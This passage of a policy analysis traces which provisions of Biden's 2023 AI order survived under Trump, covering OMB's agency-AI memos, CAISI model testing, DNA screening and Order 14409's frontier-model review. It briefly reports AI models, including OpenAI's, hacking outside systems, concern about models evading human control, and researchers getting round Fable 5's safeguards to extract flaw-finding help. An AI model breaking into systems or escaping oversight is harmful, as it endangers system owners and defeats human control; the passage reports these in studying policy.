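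Revoking Biden's AI order did not cancel the documents agencies had issued under it, such as OMB's memos and the framework for screening DNA orders. On 23 January, Trump signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which required three White House advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order for conflicts with a new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". It also gave them 180 days to write an action plan.

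In his first week in office, Trump gave OMB 60 days to revise, "as necessary", its two memos on using and buying AI. He did not tell OMB to withdraw them, so he expected some version to continue.

In March, Trump also reported the revocation to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), citing the laws on emergency powers. Biden had relied on those powers for his rules on foreign cloud customers, which is presumably why Trump had to notify Congress.

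### The rules for agencies' own AI

Before OMB finished its revision, a coalition led by the ACLU (2025), a civil liberties group, asked the administration to keep the core safeguards in M-24-10. The coalition argued that Trump had established their predecessors in his first term and that Congress had put some of them into law. It had an obvious reason to flatter the president, but its account was largely right.

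OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the new memo, known as M-25-21, says in a footnote that the AI in Government Act of 2020 "required the issuance of this memorandum". Biden's OMB had said much the same about M-24-10.

M-25-21 (listed in the policy database AGORA as the Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-21*, 2025) keeps most of what OMB had set up under Biden, although the White House announced that the new policies "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction".

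| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officers | Required | Kept |
| Governance boards in large agencies | Deputy secretary in the chair; at least two meetings a year | Same chair; no minimum number of meetings |
| Yearly lists of AI uses | Required | Kept |
| AI that needs safeguards | Two categories, affecting rights or safety | One category, "high-impact" |
| Testing, impact assessment, monitoring and staff training | Required | Kept in less detail; assessments must now cover costs and carry the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
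| Discrimination | Check for disparities between groups; reduce harmful bias as well as unlawful discrimination | Check for possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice to people who suffer an adverse decision | Required | Dropped |
| Right to choose a human alternative | Required where practicable | Kept only for pilot projects, when possible |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Kept, "when appropriate" |
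| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt, under conditions |
| Systems that break the rules | Stop using them, from 1 December 2024 | Stop using them, from 3 April 2026 |

Friedler and Selbst (2025) compared the two memos in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*. They estimate that OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700, and they admit that it is often hard to tell policy changes from editorial tidying. They do see a pattern in the loss of individual notice and opt-outs. The new memo still requires agencies to manage risk, but it gives the people affected fewer ways to object. For instance, if an airport's face-matching system had counted as high-impact, the agency would still have had to test it, but M-25-21 would not have guaranteed travellers the choice of having an officer check their identity instead.

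Some published comparisons exaggerate how much the waiver rules changed. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, calls the new waiver standard more permissive because it covers rules that would create "an unacceptable impediment" to critical operations, but Biden's memo, M-24-10, used the same words. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) treats the public disclosure of waivers as new, although M-24-10 already required agencies to publish a summary of each one.

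Friedler and Selbst give several reasons for the continuity. Two statutes required guidance, and neither Biden nor Trump revoked Trump's order of December 2020. Michael Kratsios and Lynne Parker, who led the White House science office in 2025, had both worked on technology policy in Trump's first term, and Parker had stayed on for a time under Biden. Officials may also have been reluctant to draft a memo and take public comments all over again. Friedler helped to write the Blueprint and contributed to M-24-10, so she has an interest in showing that the Blueprint had lasting influence, but a side-by-side comparison of the texts supports that claim.

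It is more surprising that the compulsory safeguards survived. The 2020 Act required only advice, so Trump's officials could have made the safeguards voluntary. Instead, they kept the rule that agencies must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the safeguards. This weakens the idea that only the alarm of 2023 could have made such safeguards binding, though keeping a rule that agencies have already begun to follow is easier than creating one.

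OMB's companion memo on purchasing, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, also cited the December 2022 law that had required such guidance. OMB told agencies to check planned purchases against the nine principles in Trump's 2020 order and to avoid depending on a single supplier. The main addition was a policy of buying American AI. OMB also wanted contracts to bar suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without permission, a restriction that M-24-10 had only encouraged agencies to consider.

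When the deadline for the surviving safeguards passed in April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed compliance among the 28 agencies FedScoop contacted. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems and pulled back or retired four others. The Energy Department relabelled two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the safeguards. The Justice and Homeland Security departments were among those that had posted no update, and Homeland Security was using a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify in law enforcement.

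### Civil rights

The civil rights provisions in section 7 predated the alarm of 2023, but they lost most of their supporting policy in a day. Biden had taken much of the section from his two racial equity orders and his policing order, and Order 14148 revoked all three along with the AI order. Trump also told every agency to take "immediate steps" to end what he called unlawful diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) ideology.

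In another order that April, Trump rejected the legal theory of disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can count as discrimination if it harms one group more than others without good reason. Friedler and Selbst point out that this theory matters far more for algorithms than theories of deliberate bias, because people rarely instruct hiring software to reject women. According to Langevin, the Labor Department's guidance on avoiding discrimination when hiring with AI has disappeared from government websites.

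M-25-21 kept some civil rights provisions. An agency's impact assessment must still describe any data about legally protected groups and the measures planned against problems such as unlawful discrimination. Civil rights officials still sit on the governance boards. Friedler and Selbst think OMB could not remove the subject entirely because the 2020 Act and Trump's first-term order both cover it. But even the statute gave limited protection, since OMB removed the word "bias" from the memo although Congress had asked for guidance on reducing it.

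NIST's risk framework had a stronger legal basis, since Congress had told the agency to write one. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published on 23 July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to revise the framework rather than abolish it, by removing references to misinformation, DEI and climate change. The law also limits what NIST can remove, because it requires the framework to define terms including "bias".

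### Model testing under a new name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The institute should have been one of the first things to go, since no law required it and Biden's order did not mention it.

Lutnick presented this as a break with the past, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. But the centre's duties resembled those the institute had under Biden. It would be the industry's main contact in government for testing commercial models, the role Biden had given the institute in his national security memorandum of October 2024. It would also make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons, all of which had been on Biden's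 list.

The changes were mostly in emphasis and foreign policy. Lutnick told the centre to assess rival countries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. He did not list models that evade human control, the most distinctive danger in Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model, and the centre's new name left out the word "Safety".

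In the Action Plan, the White House then gave CAISI the further task of evaluating the most powerful models with their developers, acknowledging that these models might soon pose new national security risks in cyberattacks and weapons development. The plan also called for research on how models work and how to control them, so the wider concern about control remained in government.

The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that CAISI had a continuing evaluation programme by August 2026. CAISI had published results for two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking abilities of a third, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center could not tell from public records whether agencies used these results when buying AI or protecting infrastructure.

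Testing survived because the new administration found its own uses for it, including competition with China. Its survival doesn't show that the policy predated the alarm of 2023. The compulsory reports from developers, which were based on much the same list of dangers, ended when Trump revoked Biden's order.

### Screening DNA orders

Trump's order of 5 May 2025 on the safety of biological research was mainly about experiments that make pathogens more dangerous. He ended federal funding for such work in countries including China and paused it in the United States until officials had written a new policy. Concern about these experiments predated ChatGPT and came in large part from the argument over whether COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory.

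The same order gave the White House science office 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace Biden's 2024 framework for screening DNA orders. Trump wanted screening that was "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", with penalties for breaking the rules. He also kept Biden's rule that federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that screen.

In July, the Action Plan went further by calling for enforcement instead of reliance on sellers' own statements, and for a way for sellers to warn one another about suspicious customers. Trump's policy was therefore stricter than Biden's on paper.

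More than a year later, in August 2026, the Wilson Center reported that the 2024 framework still applied to federal life-science funding. It found neither the new enforcement mechanisms nor the system for sharing warnings. The policy survived both because Trump endorsed its aim and because officials had not finished writing its replacement.

Such delays were common across the plan. The Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. It could not verify the other 33 from public records. A policy's inclusion in the Action Plan is therefore good evidence that the White House still wanted it, but much weaker evidence that anyone was carrying it out.

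### Predicted and actual survival

The table below applies the simple rule to twelve groups of provisions. The rule predicts that the first six would survive because they had a basis in earlier law or policy, and that the last six would fall because they were added in 2023.

| Group | Main basis | Predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core rules for agencies' AI | Law of 2020 | Survive | Survived in M-25-21 |
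| Guidance on buying AI | Law of December 2022 | Survive | Survived in M-25-22 |
| NIST's risk framework | Law of 2020 | Survive | Survived, with instructions to revise it |
| Research-resource pilot | Law of 2020 and its task force | Survive | Survived and grew |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Trump's order of January 2021 | Survive | Order still in force; no final rule known |
| Equity and civil rights | Biden's orders and the Blueprint | Survive | Mostly fell |
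| Compulsory safeguards for agencies' AI | Biden's choice | Fall | Survived with cuts |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Biden's choice | Fall | Survived under CAISI |
| Funding condition on DNA screening | Biden's choice | Fall | Survived, awaiting a replacement |
| Encouraging agencies to use generative AI | Biden's choice | Fall | Survived and expanded |
| Reports from developers | Biden's choice, under a 1950 law | Fall | Fell |
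| Reports on foreign training runs | Biden's choice, under emergency powers | Fall | Fell |

The research-resource pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by August 2026, with help from 13 agencies and 28 private contributors, according to the Wilson Center. Biden had discouraged agencies from banning generative AI, and Trump's officials went further in the same direction. M-25-21 required each agency to write a policy on generative AI use within 270 days, and in August 2025 the General Services Administration launched USAi, a platform that gives federal staff access to general-purpose AI.

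The rule that inherited provisions survived and new ones fell is right for seven of the twelve groups, little better than a coin toss. Five of the six older groups survived, but so did four of the six new ones. If a provision starts with an even chance of having been inherited, Bayes' rule raises that chance to only 56 percent if it survived and lowers it to 33 percent if it fell. These rates are unreliable because there are only twelve groups, which were drawn up by hand and overlap in places. Dividing the order differently would give other numbers, but no reasonable division would make survival more than weak evidence of where a provision came from.

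All four of the older groups backed by a law survived, even though the law on the research resource required only a plan. The other two older groups rested on presidential orders, which were equally easy to cancel, so their survival depended on the president. Trump kept the cloud order he had signed himself and revoked Biden's equity orders. The equity work ended because the new administration opposed it, which is no reason to doubt that it began in 2021.

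Trump's officials kept the 2023 additions that helped the government use AI, judge foreign models or guard against biological attack. They were also willing to keep requirements that fell on agencies or recipients of federal grants. The two additions that disappeared would both have required companies to report on the training of very large models.

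## Federal testing of frontier models returns in 2026

The Trump administration revoked Biden's order, had little sympathy for the worries behind it, and stopped asking developers for reports. By June 2026, however, it was asking them for their models for testing. If it still arrived at similar measures, the surge of alarm in 2023 may have mattered less than it seemed.

### Mythos and the May agreements

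In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. The company judged it too good at finding weaknesses in software, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. Only selected organisations could use it, for defensive work. Automated discovery of software flaws was one of the dangers in the 2023 order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, though it was mostly a forecast when Biden signed the order.

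Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector, and Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was receptive. Around the end of April, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on early plans. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

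On 5 May CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none. This lets evaluators measure what a model can do, since tests of the public version might mostly measure how often it refuses. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

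The agreements were less of a break with the White House's earlier approach than the sharp change that Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described. The White House had already told CAISI to evaluate the most powerful models in its Action Plan of July 2025, nine months before Mythos, and NIST cited that plan when it announced the agreements. Mythos may have hurried the negotiations.

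### The order Trump nearly signed in May

Trump was due to sign an executive order on frontier models on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The most detailed account comes from BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that allowed 30 days. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had delayed the order but lost the argument over it, because Trump signed "practically the same document".

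Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, on promoting advanced AI innovation and security, sets up the following process:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
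3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

Under the text, the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before general release.

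Trump devoted most of the rest of the order to defending computer systems. He told the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to form a clearinghouse that would find software flaws with AI companies' help and coordinate repairs. Biden had ordered a smaller effort in 2023, telling two departments to try using large language models on flaws in government software.

### The two orders compared

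The closest counterpart in Biden's order is section 4.2(a), on reports from developers.

| | Section 4.2(a), 2023 | Order 14409, section 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is it compulsory? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Potential dual-use foundation models; interim threshold of 10²⁶ training operations | Models that reach a classified level of cyber ability |
| Which dangers? | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, influence over real or virtual events, self-replication | Cyberattacks |
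| What does the government receive? | Reports on training plans, security and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
| When? | From the planning stage, with no end date | For up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Who leads? | Commerce Department | NSA, Treasury and Homeland Security |
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | General presidential authority; no statute named |

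The Scientific American article *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes Biden's push for safety as voluntary too. That was true of most of his order, but these reports were mandatory.

Section 3 compels nobody, so Trump needed no statute like the Defense Production Act. But a developer can decline to take part, and the government may then learn nothing about its model.

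Under Biden's compute threshold, a developer knew before training whether it had to report. Under order 14409, a developer may have to ask whether its model is covered, because the NSA's threshold is classified. But the order's test of ability can identify a dangerous model trained with less compute than Biden's threshold.

The government can learn more from access to a model than from a company's report on its own tests, at least about the dangers that evaluators check. But Biden's officials would have heard about a training run months before the model existed. The process in order 14409 lets the government examine a narrower danger more closely, but at a later stage.

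### A ban on licensing, and an export licence ten days later

Section 3(c) of Trump's order says that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. The clause doesn't remove agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to either version, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not check users' nationality at such short notice, so it shut off both models for everyone.

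Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards that made the model identify software flaws. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models already on sale could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could check the claim. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that Anthropic itself had considered the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so a way round them was a fair reason for concern.

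Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on rules meant to keep exports from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the use of these powers novel. The department had said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

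On 26 June Commerce let certain partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time.

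The government had kept a commercial model off the market for more than two weeks. Biden's order gave nobody that power, although Alstott had recommended it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. After June, developers deciding whether to join the "voluntary" process had to consider what Commerce might do if they stayed out.

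### The unpublished framework

Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary process in detail. On 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline, but would not disclose the framework's contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The order makes the tests classified, but not the framework.

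People who had attended briefings disclosed some of the framework's contents. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but clearly defines neither term. Models under review would be kept in high-security storage with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several offices would take part, and they encouraged companies to submit nearly final models. Mitchell reported in *SCOOP* (2026) that the framework left out models whose weights anyone can download, though officials told companies they were considering adding them.

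People who usually disagree with each other objected to the secrecy. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's had. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which favours stronger AI rules, and 27 other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories included the Center for American Progress, which had campaigned for Biden's order, and Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group.

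The groups accepted that some details might have to stay secret. But they argued that Congress needed to see the framework while writing AI laws, and that sharing it only with the largest companies put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage. The next day, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework.

Biden's reporting scheme was easier to inspect, because its thresholds and the subjects of its questions were public.

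### The September accord and the December deadlines

On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The accord came after several safety failures in which AI models, including OpenAI's, hacked outside systems.

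The accord looks a lot like the voluntary commitments of July 2023, which five of its six signatories, all but xAI, had also joined. Both left room for later laws, although Biden's White House said outright that binding rules would follow, while the accord refers only vaguely to "laws or regulations". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord "a start".

Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force on 4 October, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Its members met the six companies on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it owns. The White House then announced dates for carrying out the accord:

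| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no set deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

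*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the controls should "monitor the alignment of models" and ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways". This is close to the danger that Lutnick had left off his list in 2025, a model that evades human control. Concern about it returned after models had got into other people's systems. Order 14409, signed before the accord, doesn't address this danger.

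### Would capable models have brought this anyway?

One reason to think the 2026 measures would have come without the events of 2023 is their timing. Anthropic said on 30 June that it had spent ten weeks working with the government on the approach behind Trump's order, so that work began in the second half of April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos. Cameron reports that Mythos partly inspired the abandoned draft. The officials involved did not want to revive Biden's policy, and they gave the main jobs to the NSA, the Treasury and Homeland Security, all of which existed long before ChatGPT. The export directive rested on a 2018 law.

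On this account, any administration would eventually have started testing models once they could break into computer systems. The alarm of 2023 brought the tests forward by two or three years. It also affected what they covered, because Biden acted before anyone knew which danger would arrive first and so asked about several.

The weakness in this argument is that the 2026 testing built on earlier work. Officials could ask for early access partly because companies had been giving it since 2024. Anthropic described its new promises to the government as building on "nearly two years of pre-existing collaborations" on testing before release. CAISI already had the 2024 agreements to renegotiate and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government in place since November 2024. When Commerce restricted Fable, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards before the controls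 were lifted. Without those researchers, the government would have had to rely on Anthropic's assurance that the new safeguards worked or quickly find other testers.

Some evidence weighs against giving CAISI too much credit. Trump's order 14409 included it only indirectly, by having the lead agencies consult the commerce secretary "through" the director of NIST. Days later, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. The warning about Fable came from Amazon and went to Bessent. That spring, the centre's new director, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out after four days. But according to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times was reporting by early July that CAISI and the NSA would both have a crucial role in setting standards.

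Both accounts can be right. Mythos better explains why Trump's officials changed course in the spring of 2026, while the work done since 2023 better explains how CAISI could sign three more testing agreements within weeks and check a disputed safeguard in June. The evidence for each explanation is moderate.

Without the surge, some federal testing for cyber abilities would therefore probably have begun in 2026, but with less preparation. The Fable episode suggests how that might have gone. Commerce acted on a single company's finding, used a law written for other purposes, and cut off all users because it was worried about foreign ones. Without a testing centre or an existing relationship with Anthropic, Commerce might have taken much longer to restore access. Compulsory reports on biological weapons or self-replication seem less likely in that scenario, since even the administration that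 had seen Mythos did not bring them back.

### Evidence that would settle it

The drafts of order 14409 and the August framework would be the most useful documents. If they reuse clauses from the 2024 agreements, the government was extending what it already had. If the NSA wrote them from scratch, the case for independent invention becomes much stronger. The origin of the classified tests matters too, because CAISI may have supplied the questions, the software or the staff. An NSA programme for testing language models that began before 2023 would be strong evidence that the surge was not needed.

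It would also help to know how officials first learned what Mythos could do. If they heard it from CAISI's evaluators rather than from Anthropic or a bank, that would suggest that the institutions built since 2023 played a part.

It could also help to compare Anthropic and OpenAI, which had dealt with the testing body since 2024, with a company that had no earlier agreement. If that company took much longer to hand over its first model, the earlier agreements probably mattered. If it took about the same time, the government could have started from nothing in 2026 without losing much.

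Comparing other countries is a rougher way to test the two explanations. Britain doesn't help separate them, because it set up its own AI safety institute in 2023. If a government that had no such institute in April 2026 still managed to test Mythos within a few months, that would show that a capable model and a worried finance minister were enough to bring about testing.
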